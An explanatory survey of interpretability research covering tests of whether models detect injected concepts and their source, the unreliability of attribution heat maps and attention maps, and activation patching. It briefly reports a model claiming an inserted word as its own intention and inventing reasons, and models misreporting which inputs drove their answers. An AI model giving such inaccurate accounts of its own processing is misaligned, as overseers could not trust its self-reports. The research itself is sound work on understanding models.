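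They measured strength relative to the activation already present, so a strength of 0.2 adds a vector one fifth as long as that activation. They made most of their injections in layer 37 of Gemma-3-27B while the model was producing its answer. With a blank grey image and a strength of 0.2, Gemma detected the injection in 44.7% of trials and succeeded fully in 34.7%. It reported an injection in only 3 of 972 trials without one.

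The injection might just have made the concept's name easier to say. As a baseline, the researchers made the same injection but asked for the first word that came to mind. Gemma then gave the exact concept word in 3.3% of trials, compared with 31.3% when asked about an injected thought. LLaVA-1.5-7B could not be compared because it did not follow the baseline instructions, and none of the remaining models beat its baseline. Qwen3-VL-8B, for example, reported 61% of injections but gave the exact word in only 3.3% of trials, below its baseline of 8.7%. Only Gemma's results therefore provide evidence that a model can name an injected thought in this test.

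Gemma was much less reliable about the source. As the strength rose from 0.1 to 0.2 and 0.4, the share of trials in which it reported the concept as visible on the blank image rose from 0% to 22.7% and 51%. A stronger signal did not make the correct source easier to recognise. (At 0.4, injections could also disrupt the required answer format.)

Gemma's success rate in reporting injected concepts fell from 34.7% to 2.7% when the image showed an unrelated object, although it usually named the object correctly. Detection also fell, from 44.7% to 15.3%, so most of the lost reports were cases where Gemma no longer noticed the injection. At layer 33, by contrast, detection stayed at about 45% with an object visible, and Gemma correctly reported both the object and the injected concept in 9% of trials. LLaVA's success rate rose from 6.7% to 16% when an object was visible.

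When the image and the injection contained the same concept, Gemma nearly always reported seeing the concept but rarely reported the injected thought as well. At layer 37, it reported both in about 1% of trials.

Gemma's statement about the source also depended heavily on how the prompt described the possibilities. With the same injection but without the sentence saying that thoughts were separate from the image, its success rate on the blank image fell to 10%, and it reported the concept as visible in 65% of trials.

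### Where the concept enters

Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues also injected concepts where image information normally travels, using visual vectors built from the model's activations on images of each concept. The table gives results for Gemma on a blank image.

| What the researchers added, and where | Concept reported as seen | Injection reported | Concept correctly reported as a thought |
|---|---|---|---|
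| Visual concept, in the image encoder | 43.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Visual concept, at image tokens, layer 5 | 62.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Visual concept, at image tokens, layer 21 | 46.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Random vector, at image tokens, layer 21 | 0% | 46.0% | – |
| Text-derived concept, at answer tokens, layer 37 | 22.7% | 44.7% | 34.7% |

The rows differ in the strength and type of vector as well as in location, so the table does not isolate the effect of location. The random vectors are still a useful comparison. Gemma reported many of those added at the image tokens as injections, but when the researchers added a recognisable concept there, it described the concept as part of the picture.

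A learned default would explain this. In training, almost any signal for "pizza" at the image tokens would have come from a picture of pizza, so "seen" is normally the right answer. It is less clear whether the model's activations also contained information that the concept was injected, which the model failed to use. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues did not train a probe to distinguish injected concepts from seen ones at these positions. A successful probe would show that the source was recoverable and that the error lay in how the model used the information. If every such probe failed, the later layers might have no information that distinguishes the two.

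The error also occurred when the prompt did not mention thoughts. The researchers asked Gemma for one-sentence captions of 108 real photographs and injected a concept absent from the photograph's annotations. The concept appeared in 87% of captions when they added its visual vector at the image tokens in layer 21. When they injected the concept while the model wrote its answer, it appeared in 5% of captions at a strength of 0.2 and 42% at 0.4. It appeared in none without an injection.

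But when they asked directly whether the object was in the image, the share of "yes" answers rose only from 7% to between 12% and 19%, and unrelated or random vectors had much the same effect. A developer who checked for false objects only with yes-or-no questions would miss most of the errors in the captions. The experiment shows one way a false object can enter a description, but it does not show that ordinary hallucinations arise this way.

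### When the picture takes over

To find out when a visible object starts to suppress reports of a thought, Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues replaced the activations at all 256 image tokens, from a chosen layer onward, with those from the blank grey image. The text positions could therefore read the real picture only in earlier layers.

When the replacement began at layer 5 or 15, Gemma correctly reported the injected thought in about 33% of trials, almost as often as on a blank image. When it began at layer 25 or later, the rate stayed below 3%, and Gemma reported the injected concept as visible in 69% to 77% of trials. The information that suppresses correct reports must therefore reach the text positions between layers 15 and 25, so removing the picture after that does not restore them.

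The researchers injected the concept at layer 37. They suggest that earlier layers had already encoded the presence of an object, and that the injected concept then supplied its identity. This explanation fits the results, but the researchers did not directly measure a separate signal for the presence of an object.

### A blocked report or a wrong source

When a model does not report an injected thought, it may have missed the thought or misattributed it. To separate the two, Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues looked for a direction that controls whether Gemma answers "yes" when asked about an injection. They split trials that contained an injection by how strongly the model leaned toward "yes" or "no". They took the difference between the two groups' average activations at layer 45 as the direction, then added it in trials with other concepts.

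The effect depended on the prompt:

- **A blocked report.** When the prompt asked about injection before the picture, the added direction raised reports of injection from none to 80% of trials, and Gemma correctly named the thought in 38.7%. The direction contained no information about the particular concept, so that information must already have been present.
- **A wrong source.** With a prompt adapted from Lindsey's, the direction raised reports of injection to 39%, but Gemma correctly named the thought in only 2.7% of trials. It still described the concept as visible in 49%.

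The added direction can also produce false reports. Under the standard prompt, it made Gemma report thoughts such as "apple" and "happiness" in 83% of trials without an injection. Under the prompt where it restored correct reports, it caused one false alarm on 12 neutral images, but 12 images are too few to estimate the rate well. Recovering the right concepts is therefore much stronger evidence than the extra "yes" answers. The experiment separates two patterns of failure, but it does not show that different circuits produce them.

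### Adding a third possible source

Text can also push a model toward a concept. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) point out in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that in Lindsey's test, "someone altered my activations" and "my current state is unusual" are true on exactly the same trials, so a model could pass by reporting anything unusual. The same perfect aliasing caused errors in Jayabahu's truth probe.

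To break the link, the researchers added trials in which the prompt told the model to be obsessed with a concept and relate everything to it, without directly altering the activations. When the only possible answers were "injection" and "no injection", Gemma-3-27B reported an injection in 10.9% of real injection trials and 48.5% of manipulated-prompt trials. It never reported one when the researchers neither injected a concept nor manipulated the prompt.

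The researchers then offered "prompt manipulation" as a third answer. The models still did not reliably separate it from injection. With one wording of the test, Llama-3.1-70B answered as follows:

| What the researchers did | "Injection" | "Prompt manipulation" | "Neither" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injected a concept | 40.2% | 37.6% | 21.5% |
| Manipulated the prompt | 17.3% | 27.7% | 55.0% |
| Neither | 11.7% | 22.3% | 66.1% |

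Llama's answers give some information about the source of the interference. Among trials where it reported either kind, it chose "injection" 52% of the time after a real injection and 38% after a manipulated prompt. But results varied widely between concepts, and the difference is too small to make Llama's answer a reliable guide to the source. The manipulated prompt also explicitly instructed Llama to talk about the concept, so the evidence it needed was in the prompt itself.

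Singh and colleagues could not test the Claude models that Lindsey used. For every model except Gemma, they injected the concept only at the final line of the prompt, because continuing the injection during the answer made the text unintelligible. A more capable model, or one trained for the task, might distinguish the two cases. Still, their result shows that success with two options does not establish that a model recognises interventions on its activations.

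### Can a model know the content but not the source?

This failure does not show that the models have no access to their internal states. A person may remember an idea accurately but be unsure whether they read it or thought of it themselves. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that a system could similarly monitor the content of its states without tracking their origin. Conversely, a simple detector could report the right source by recognising some telltale sign of injection, without any wider access to the model's states.

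In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) found evidence of content without a source in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. They injected a concept vector while the model processed the first exchange of a conversation, then removed it before asking about the injection, so any correct answer had to draw on activations stored from earlier tokens. With a plain prompt, the injection raised the probability of "yes" only from 0.2% to 0.3%. When the prompt included a document explaining how information from earlier tokens could reach the model's answer, the injection raised it from 0.8% to 39.9%.

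They also gave the model a list of nine concepts and read its highest-scoring answer from a layer near the end of the network. In their best condition, this answer was correct in 99.9% of cases for "programming", 89% for "death" and 86% for "truth", but never for "cats" or "bread". Random disturbance would not produce this pattern. Lederman and Mahowald object that an injected vector may raise the probability of its own concept without the model recognising anything, so choosing from a list is not clear proof of introspection.

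To test whether the model could identify the kind of intervention, Pearson-Vogel and colleagues falsely told it in some trials that they had changed its weights by fine-tuning. The model detected the injection about as well as when they described the method correctly. With the explanatory document, accuracy was 84% under the false description and 70% under the true one, where chance is 50%. The model could therefore respond to the injected signal without correctly identifying how it got there.

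A model's account of its own intentions can be wrong in a similar way. Lindsey asked Opus 4.1 what word came to mind as it read a sentence, but forced its reply to be an unrelated word, such as "bread". When asked afterwards, the model normally replied that the word had been an accident. If Lindsey had injected the concept of bread while the model read the sentence, it was more likely to reply that it had meant the word, and sometimes invented a reason. Injecting the concept after the forced reply had no similar effect. The model apparently used its earlier activations to judge whether it had meant the word, which led it to claim a word that someone else had inserted. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues did not find this effect in Gemma, which accepted the inserted word in at most 1.3% of trials after an injection.

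### Finding the altered sentence

Models do better when asked which part of a text an injection affected. Hahami and colleagues showed Llama-3.1-8B ten numbered sentences, injected a concept at the tokens of one, and asked the model which sentence had received it. They moved the injection through all ten positions so that a preference for a particular number could not explain the result. Accuracy reached 88% for an injection at layer 2, versus 10% for guessing. A general bias toward "yes" could not produce this accuracy. In a related task, the model identified with up to 83% accuracy which of two sentences had received the stronger injection.

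Both abilities disappeared when the injection came at later layers. Hahami and colleagues found part of the reason in a five-sentence version of the experiment. Each layer has 32 attention heads that work in parallel. After an injection at layer 2, the attention of every head in layer 3 increased most toward the altered sentence. The correct answer then emerged gradually over many later layers, while the disturbance faded. An injection near the end of the network leaves too few layers for this process.

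In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) repeated the task with nine sentences on the final base model of OLMo 3 32B. The model found the altered sentence in 89.6% of trials when the injection was at layer 0, but only 37.7% when it was at layer 6. A poor score at one layer therefore does not show that a model is generally unable to do the task.

A linear probe trained on the same model's activations reached 99.1% accuracy. Early in training, the probe had already reached 98.3% while the model's answers were still at chance. Even in a network with random, untrained weights, the probe was right in 37.2% of trials, about three times chance. The location of an injection is therefore easy to read from the activations, and a model that learns to report it may not have become better at monitoring its processing more broadly.

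The question also includes the fact that someone altered a sentence internally, so the model only has to identify which one. In the terms used for the man with the sore elbow, the model has to identify where the signal was carried, but not what caused it. A model could find the right sentence every time and still confuse an injected concept with something it had read.

### Which input decided the answer?

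All of these experiments create activations that may never occur in ordinary use. Lindsey warns that it is unclear how the results carry over to natural conditions, and this uncertainty applies to failures as well as successes. A model that has never had to distinguish injections from pictures may still be able to report the sources of its ordinary signals. It may also do worse on ordinary signals, because they often have several sources at once.

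Javadov, Schoess and von Wangenheim (2026), in *I Don't Miss You, but I Do*, tested ten vision-language models without altering any activations. In one task, a model chose a film's genres from a plot summary and a poster. It also stated which genres it would have chosen from the summary alone and from the poster alone. The researchers then ran it with each input alone and checked which of these runs gave the same answer as the two inputs together. They applied the same rule to the model's predictions:

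| Input that gives the same answer by itself | According to the models | In actual runs |
|---|---|---|
| Only the plot summary | 48.8% | 25.5% |
| Only the poster | 8.3% | 16.9% |
| Either one | 28.6% | 19.6% |
| Neither one | 14.3% | 38.0% |

The models credited the summary alone about twice as often as the runs supported and greatly understated how often the answer depended on the combination. These are overall shares, so they do not show how often a model was right about a particular film.

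The models also underestimated the effect of information they had not received. Javadov and colleagues gave them one of two inputs and asked what they would answer with both. In the median case, models predicted a change for 9.6% of films, but adding the missing input changed the answer for 70.1%. Across all four tasks, answers changed more often than predicted in 78 of 80 combinations of model, task and missing input.

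Some of this gap comes from the method. The prompt included a hint that repeating the current answer was expected if the missing input would add nothing. Removing that hint in tests of two models raised the median predicted rate on films from 10.3% to 32%. Merely asking for a self-report also changed some answers. But the gap remained in most cases when the researchers changed the wording or used the same prompt format for both sides of the comparison.

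The models did better on a set of 55 driving questions. Each question came with images from six cameras and annotations showing which view contained the evidence. The researchers divided the cameras into two groups of three. When a model's statements identified one group as decisive, that group contained the annotated view 97.3% of the time. When the researchers instead ran the model on each group separately and this singled out one group, it was the correct one 86.9% of the time.

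This is encouraging, but it does not show that the models observed what their answers depended on. A model asked about a cyclist can look for the camera that shows the cyclist, as could a person who knew nothing about the model's activations. Javadov and colleagues note that a model can name the annotated group even when its answer did not depend on that group.

Singh and colleagues found the same problem in tests that ask models to predict labels derived from their own activations. One test scored how strongly a model's internal states favoured a fact it had learned, such as Paris being the capital of France, over a false claim in the prompt. The model then had to predict which of three ranges each example's score fell into. For the learned fact, Gemma-3-27B was right 48% of the time. A probe given only the initial vectors for the names, before the model had processed them in context, was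 right 57% of the time. The model may have been reading its internal states, but it could have done at least as well from the names alone.

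## Can attribution credit the wrong word or image patch?

To find which input decided a model's answer, researchers can compute a score for each word or image patch and display the scores as a heat map, instead of asking the model. The map can mislead if a score belongs to a position inside the network whose content came from elsewhere in the input. It can also mislead if the position is right but the score measures something other than what the reader assumes.

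### How attention mixes positions

At each token position $t$, an attention head computes a weighted average over the positions it can read:

$$o_t = \sum_j a_{tj}\,V h_j.$$

Here $h_j$ is the vector at position $j$, $V$ is a matrix of learned weights, and the attention weights $a_{tj}$ are positive and add up to 1. The layer adds the result to the residual stream at position $t$, so from then on the stream there contains information from other positions.

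Suppose a review ends with the words "not good." and a model judges the review from its vector at the full stop. In the first layer, the position of "good" keeps 40% of its own content and takes 60% from "not", while the other two positions keep what they have. In the second layer, the full stop takes 80% from the position of "good" and 10% from "not", and keeps 10% of its own. (The numbers are invented, and they leave out the learned matrices and the MLPs.) Someone who looks only at the second layer would give "good" 80% of the credit. But by then that position held more of "not" than of "good". In terms of the original words, the full stop contains

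$$\text{not: } 0.8 \times 0.6 + 0.1 = 0.58, \qquad \text{good: } 0.8 \times 0.4 = 0.32, \qquad \text{full stop: } 0.10.$$

Attribution can credit the wrong word when it assigns a hidden position's score directly to the word in the same place, because that position can mix information from several words. Gradient methods that follow the computation all the way back to the input vectors account for this mixing.

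Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, measured the mixing in BERT, an early language model with 12 layers, by calculating how sensitive each hidden vector was to a very small change in each input token. The token at the same position accounted for a median of 30.6% of the total sensitivity after the first layer, 14.4% after the sixth and 10.7% after the last. In the last two layers, another token had a larger share at 30% of positions.

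Even so, a linear mapping recovered the original token from 93% of the last layer's vectors. A probe could therefore recover the word "good" from a position where most of the content came from other words.

Attention weights are an even less direct guide. Brunner and colleagues proved that when a text has more tokens than an attention head's vectors have dimensions (64 in BERT), infinitely many sets of weights can give the same output. A large weight may therefore have no effect on the output. In BERT's middle layers, for example, attention seemed to peak at a marker that separates sentences, but the peak disappeared when the researchers removed the part of the weights that had no effect.

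In some models, punctuation holds the content of whole sentences. Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models*, trained three models on prompts such as "Harry is tall. Tall people are round. Is Harry round?" They then set the activations at a chosen layer to zero everywhere except at the full stops and question mark. In the last five of GPT-2's 12 layers, accuracy stayed high. When they set only the punctuation to zero, accuracy collapsed. The pattern was much weaker in a DeepSeek model, and in Gemma no layer passed both tests.

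A high score at a full stop in GPT-2's late layers therefore probably reflects the words before it. But a high score for punctuation in the input can be correct. *LLM-Microscope* (2025) found that deleting punctuation and common function words from prompts consistently lowered language models' performance. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) found that inserting commas at clause boundaries improved predictions more than inserting comparable content words did. The model may use the punctuation positions to store information from the surrounding words.

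### Background patches that describe the whole picture

A vision transformer cuts an image into small square patches and turns each into a token. It usually adds a class token, whose final vector summarises the image. Researchers often display the attention from the class token to each patch as a map of which patches the model used.

In *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023) found a problem with these maps in DINOv2, a widely used vision model. DINOv2's attention maps had bright spots in empty background, and an object-finding method that had worked well with its predecessor, DINO, did badly with it. The researchers measured the norm, or length, of each patch's final vector in the largest version of DINOv2. Most norms were below 100, but 2.37% were above 150. These outliers were usually on patches that looked very much like their neighbours, such as plain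 background.

To find out what the outliers contained, the researchers trained linear probes on the vector of a single patch:

| What the probe had to identify | Accuracy from an ordinary patch | Accuracy from an outlier |
|---|---|---|
| The patch's position in the image | 41.7% | 22.8% |
| The type of aircraft in the image | 17.1% | 79.1% |
| The model of car in the image | 10.8% | 85.2% |
| The image's category in ImageNet, a general collection | 65.8% | 69.0% |

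The outliers held less information about their own location and more about the whole image. Darcet and colleagues concluded that the model reuses low-information patches as storage.

If the class token attends to such a patch in the sky above an aeroplane, the attention map shows this accurately. But someone who concludes that the model identified the plane from the sky makes the same kind of error as the brain in referred pain. The vector at that position can carry information about the sky or the plane, but the map shows only the position, and the viewer assumes by default that the vector describes the patch there.

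Darcet and colleagues removed the outliers from the patches by training models with a few extra tokens, called registers, that correspond to no part of the image. On one standard test of finding objects, DINOv2's score rose from 35.3% to 55.4%, but OpenCLIP's fell slightly, from 38.8% to 37.1%.

*Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (Jiang, Dravid and colleagues, 2025) reports that fewer than ten units in one layer of OpenCLIP seemed to drive the outliers. The researchers could place the outliers on any patches they chose, even in the shape of a heart, by changing where such units were active. The class token's attention moved to those patches, although the picture had not changed. A patch that is bright in an attention map therefore need not contain anything relevant to the model's answer.

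Moving the outliers to a blank token added to an already trained model raised DINOv2's object-finding score from 32.2% to 53.8%. Switching the units off instead lowered OpenCLIP's ImageNet accuracy by about 20%, so the model needs the outliers somewhere.

An outlier also overwrites what its patch originally held. Jiang and colleagues used this to defend against attacks in which misleading words written over an object make a model misclassify it. Moving outliers onto the words cut the attacks' success rate from 50.5% to 7.5%.

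Vision-language models can inherit the problem from their image encoders. When LLaVA-Llama-3-8B answered questions, its language model attended to outliers from the image encoder, which appeared as bright spots in the attention maps. Adding a blank token to the encoder removed the spots, but the average score on eight benchmarks stayed at 46.2, so the spots were evidently a poor guide to which parts of the picture the answers depended on.

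Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues repeated the original experiments on more models in *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (2026). In the largest DINOv2, a medium-sized DeiT3 and a smaller OpenCLIP, predicting the ImageNet category from a single outlier was 10 to 18 percentage points more accurate than predicting it from an ordinary patch. Outliers therefore also occur in smaller models, although the work on DINOv2 had suggested they were limited to very large ones.

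But the pattern did not hold in every case. Some bright spots in the attention maps of DINOv2-Large lacked unusually high norms, so a check of norms alone would miss them. In PVT, a vision transformer that reduces the image's resolution in stages, outliers predicted the category less accurately than ordinary patches did (63.5% against 69.3%) and predicted their own position perfectly.

These differences weaken later evidence that outliers are unimportant. Varma, Rufail and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens*, removed the five most active features from register tokens and, in a separate model, from high-norm patches. The similarity between the original and altered representations fell by 48.17% for registers and 0.31% for patches. However, they used DINOv2-Small, in which Baxevanakis and colleagues had found no real outliers, so the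 patches with the highest norms may be ordinary ones. Removing the five least active register features also reduced similarity by 47.05%, so the register result does not show that the most active features mattered most.

Some designers now rely on registers to carry information. *VGGT-Ω* (2026), a model that processes several images together, uses them to pass information between images and keeps them for later tasks.

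### Inputs that carry the same information

Even when a method correctly traces a signal to the input, the result can still be ambiguous if two inputs vary together. If inputs $a$ and $b$ are always equal in the training data, an experimenter cannot tell from that data whether a model returns $a$, $b$ or their average. As with the two labels in Jayabahu's game, the experimenter can find out by testing cases where the two differ, but here they could also inspect the model.

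When two inputs are correlated but not identical, their Shapley values depend on how the method fills in the inputs it has not yet added. The interventional version draws values from the data without regard to the inputs already present. The conditional version draws values that are likely given those inputs, and Sundararajan and Najmi found that it can credit inputs the model ignores.

Suppose the model returns $a$ and ignores $b$. Both inputs have an average of 0 and the same spread, their correlation is 0.8, and on this occasion both equal 1. If the relationship is linear, knowing that $b = 1$ raises the expected value of $a$ from 0 to 0.8. In the conditional version, $b$ therefore gets 0.8 if it comes first and 0 if it comes second:

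| | Credit to $a$ | Credit to $b$ |
|---|---|---|
| Interventional | 1 | 0 |
| Conditional | (1 + 0.2)/2 = 0.6 | (0 + 0.8)/2 = 0.4 |

The interventional score gives the unused input no credit. However, computing it requires running the model on combinations that may never occur in the data, such as a dog's head on a cat's body, and the model may produce odd outputs on those.

The choice of baseline also affects which pixels get credit. Lundstrom and colleagues point out that integrated gradients with a black baseline gives every black pixel a score of exactly zero, even if the model recognises a blackbird by its colour. Researchers have tried averaging the scores from a black and a white baseline, or using training images as baselines. These changes remove the automatic zero, but they also change what the image is compared with.

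Attribution methods differ in more than their baseline. Zhang and colleagues describe a framework that treats each of eight common methods as a simple approximation to the model around one input. The methods differ in which nearby inputs they consider and how they measure the approximation's error.

### What the impossibility theorems rule out

Bilodeau and colleagues prove theorems about using attribution scores to predict the effect of a small change in an input. They frame the prediction as a choice between two possible behaviours near the actual input, such as the output rising or falling as the changed input rises.

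Any rule for choosing has two success rates, one for each behaviour. Statisticians call them specificity and sensitivity. Bilodeau and colleagues take each rate for the model on which the rule does worst, and prove that if the rule sees only the score,

$$\text{specificity} + \text{sensitivity} \le 1.$$

A coin toss, which is right half the time in either case, already reaches 1.

The proof requires that the attribution method be complete and linear, that the input be free to vary around its actual value, and that the baseline include values outside that neighbourhood. It also requires a class of possible models flexible enough to combine the behaviour in question with straight-line pieces elsewhere. Ordinary neural networks are flexible enough to do this.

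When a model has only one input, as in $x(1 - x)$, completeness makes that input's score equal the change in output between the baseline and the input's actual value, whether the output is rising or falling there. The general proof covers any score and any pair of local behaviours. It constructs two models that have the same score but behave differently near the input of interest, by adjusting the models away from that input.

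Bilodeau and colleagues tested whether the problem arises in practice by training ten networks on each of five tabular datasets and three image datasets. They checked whether the scores showed which direction to change an input and whether the model was sensitive to that input. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to chance in almost every test. Plain gradients and two other local methods did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but no method did well on images.

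Besides linear models, the theorems leave open the case of a sufficiently small change to an input, where the gradient does show whether the output is sensitive to that input. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend running the model repeatedly, and they calculate how many runs this takes. In one example, with ten watermark pixels and a limit on how steeply the output can change, about 20,000 runs would detect a sensitive model more than 90% of the time and never raise a false alarm.

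### When a surprising score is correct

When an attribution highlights something irrelevant to the task, the attribution may be wrong, or the model may be using that feature. In a well-known case from 2019, a heat map for a classifier of horses and cars highlighted a photographer's watermark. The watermark was more common in one class, so a model could use it as a shortcut. If this model did, the heat map correctly showed a flaw in the model.

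A model can also have good reason to use an input that says nothing about the answer. Clark, Karastoyanov and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of whitening on explanation performance*, analyse a case with two inputs. The first is the class, coded as +1 or −1, plus noise. The second is only noise, but it is correlated with the noise in the first. If both noises have a variance of 1 and their correlation is 0.8, the best linear score is

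$$x_1 - 0.8\,x_2.$$

Subtracting part of $x_2$ cuts the noise variance from 1 to 0.36. Statisticians call a variable like $x_2$ a suppressor. An attribution method that credits $x_2$ describes the model correctly, but a doctor who took $x_2$ for a sign of disease would be wrong.

*Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) proposes a method that reduces the credit given to suppressors. The method helps show which inputs differ between the classes, but it could hide a real dependence from someone debugging the model.

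The same ambiguity affects tests of attribution methods. Clark, Karastoyanov and colleagues tested 16 methods on small images containing one of two block shapes, so they knew which pixels distinguished the classes. Across the methods, the highest scores matched the shape less often when neighbouring background pixels were correlated. Removing the correlations before training nearly restored the original precision on average, though the benefit varied between methods. However, the test counts all credit to the background as an error, and some of that credit may be correct because a model can use the background to cancel noise.

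### A planted watermark

Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, planted a shortcut in image data to test whether heat maps can expose it. They trained image classifiers on three versions of a dataset of 4,800 cat photographs and 4,800 dog photographs. A translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats in the first version, on half of each in the second, and on none in the third.

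The first group of classifiers learned the shortcut. Their AUROC was 0.92 on similar test images but 0.79 when the watermark was equally common on cats and dogs. The second group scored 0.89 on both kinds of test images.

The researchers then applied five attribution methods to the same test images, with and without the watermark. They measured how much credit the methods gave the watermark area relative to the average for the whole image. The ratio was about 1 without a watermark and about 2 with one, regardless of the classifier's training data.

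The table compares the classifiers that had learned the shortcut with those trained on the evenly distributed watermark. It gives the share of the variation in credit that each factor explained. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) passes the output's score back through the network one layer at a time.

| Method | Whether the watermark was visible | Whether it had been informative in training |
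|---|---|---|
| Deconvolution | 61% | 2% |
| Integrated gradients | 70% | 2% |
| Gradient SHAP | 68% | 2% |
| LRP, epsilon version | 70% | 3% |
| LRP, alpha-beta version | 67% | 3% |
| Edge-detection filter that ignores the classifier | 39% | 0% |

Every method gave slightly more credit to the watermark when it had been informative, but the difference was far too small for a user to recognise a shortcut from a heat map. The successful diagnosis of the horse classifier may therefore have been partly luck, since the heat map would probably have highlighted a conspicuous watermark whether or not it was informative.

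Clark and colleagues also reversed the colour code, so that high numbers stood for dark pixels instead of bright ones. The pictures were the same, and newly trained classifiers did just as well. But with Gradient SHAP and the epsilon version of LRP, adding the watermark now lowered the credit given to the watermarked area. So the scores depended partly on an arbitrary choice of how to encode brightness.

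Some of the credit given to the watermark may still have been correct, because a classifier trained on evenly distributed watermarks might use the watermark's pixels to cancel its effect on the animal underneath. Classifiers that had never seen a watermark scored 0.90 on clean images and 0.87 when half the images had one, so watermarks affected them too. The researchers also discarded the sign of each score, which might have distinguished evidence for "dog" from interference. The experiment is strongest as evidence against using the brightness of a heat map to detect a shortcut. Comparing accuracy with and without the link between watermark and animal detected the shortcut easily.

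Tests on text more often lack a planted answer. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) compared attribution methods on 60 language model failures by perturbing the input according to each method's scores. Two versions of LRP led to a correction in every case, and plain gradients did so in 96.7% of cases. The scores were therefore useful for finding a repair, but a change that corrects the answer may not remove the cause of the failure.

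Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, knew the cause because their paired texts differed only in an inserted or deleted expression of sentiment. They scored internal features rather than words. Attribution identified the features affected by an insertion with an AUROC of 0.792, but for deletions the AUROC was only 0.520, barely better than guessing. If the same is true of scores for words, a heat map will be least reliable when a model's answer depends on something the text leaves out.

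## Can ablation and patching credit the wrong component?

A score for a word or an image patch doesn't identify which component inside the network was responsible for the output. Researchers use ablation and activation patching to find that component, but later components respond to the change these methods make, and the resulting score includes their responses.

### Patching in two directions

Suppose a researcher wants to know where a model recalls a landmark's location. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, use the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in", which differ only in the landmark. The researcher runs the model on the first as the clean prompt and the second as the corrupted prompt, and saves the activations from both runs.

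Noising puts an activation from the corrupted run into the clean run. If "Rome" becomes less likely, the model needed the clean activation there. Denoising puts a clean activation into the corrupted run. If "Rome" becomes more likely, that activation was enough to bring the answer back. The researcher repeats this for each component and usually measures the logit difference, which here is the logit for "Rome" minus the logit for "Paris". A logit is the model's raw score for a possible next token before it converts scores to probabilities.

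Patching in the two directions identifies different components. Suppose components A and B feed a third component, C, which produces the answer. Let the output be 1 for the clean answer and 0 for the corrupted one.

| | Noising A alone | Denoising A alone |
|---|---|---|
| C needs both A and B | Output falls from 1 to 0 | Output stays at 0 |
| C needs only one of them | Output stays at 1 | Output rises from 0 to 1 |

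When either A or B is enough for C, noising just one of them has no effect, as with removing one input to the saturated unit. Denoising just one has no effect when C needs both. Patching C itself changes the output whether C is noised or denoised.

Heimersheim and Nanda describe an imaginary circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the combination. Noising finds both the head and the neuron, but denoising finds only the neuron. The two signals converge at the neuron, so patching in its activation from the clean run replaces the effects of both inputs and restores "Prize" even though the head is still corrupted. An analyst who concluded that the neuron recalled the phrase by itself would be crediting it with information that came from earlier components. *Weight Patching* (2026)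 similarly describes activation patching as showing where signals take effect, which includes places that only route or collect them.

The logit difference can also mislead. In the corrupted run, the model strongly favours "Paris". A patch that merely damages the model will lower the "Paris" logit, which moves the difference toward "Rome" even though the patch restored nothing. Because the intervention itself can cause this shift, Heimersheim and Nanda recommend checking the two logits separately.

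### One head with two very different scores

In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) measured how far the two directions disagree in GPT-2 Small, an early language model with 144 attention heads. They used 1,000 prompt pairs from a task called indirect object identification. In a sentence such as "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a drink to", the model should predict "Mary", the name that appears only once. The corrupted prompts contain no repeated name. Wang and colleagues (2022) had traced the model's behaviour on this task to a circuit of 26 heads, including "name mover" heads that copy the right name to the output.

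One name mover had the highest denoising score of all the heads, 2.575, but a noising score of only 0.294, which put it in twelfth place. The difference between the scores is an interaction,

$$I = \underbrace{Y_{\text{clean}} - Y_{\text{noised}}}_{\text{noising score}} - \underbrace{\left(Y_{\text{denoised}} - Y_{\text{corrupted}}\right)}_{\text{denoising score}},$$

where $Y$ is the logit difference in each run. For this head, $I = -2.281$. In the table above, the interaction is −1 when either component is enough and +1 when C needs both.

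The interaction measures how much a component's effect depends on the rest of the model. Vaidvanathan and colleagues prove that it is zero if the effects of the component and of everything that bypasses it simply add up. Otherwise, the further apart the clean and corrupted activations are, the larger it can be. In a test of subject-verb agreement where the prompts differed by one word, the heads of GPT-2 Small ranked almost identically in the two patching directions, with a correlation of 0.996. On the name task the correlation was 0.509, and in GPT-2 Medium it was 0.15.

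Using more similar prompts would make the noising and denoising scores agree, but they could still miss important components. Nine heads in the circuit help detect the repeated name. Noising ranked all nine among the top 26 heads, while denoising ranked only one there, because a corrupted prompt has no repeated name to detect. When the researchers instead swapped the two names, so that both prompts contained a repetition, the rankings nearly matched, but noising left four of the nine out of the top 26.

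Ablating the circuit's 26 heads lowered the logit difference by 4.75, but ablating all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. The other 118 heads raised the logit difference by 1.44 when the circuit was intact but lowered it by 1.08 when the circuit was ablated, so no single number can describe their contribution.

### When other components compensate

Wang and colleagues also found heads that seemed to take over when the name movers were removed. Heimersheim and Nanda compare such backup heads to a case in which either of two components is enough on its own. Because of this redundancy, removing the main component has little effect, so its ablation score understates its normal role.

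McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, looked for the same behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model, using 1,209 factual prompts. They replaced one attention layer's output with its output on other prompts and measured how each later layer's direct contribution to the model's top answer changed. In their examples, a later attention layer contributed more, and late MLPs that had been lowering the answer's logit lowered it less. At middle layers, these responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. Wang and colleagues had suggested that models learn to compensate because of dropout, which randomly switches units off during training, but this model was trained without it.

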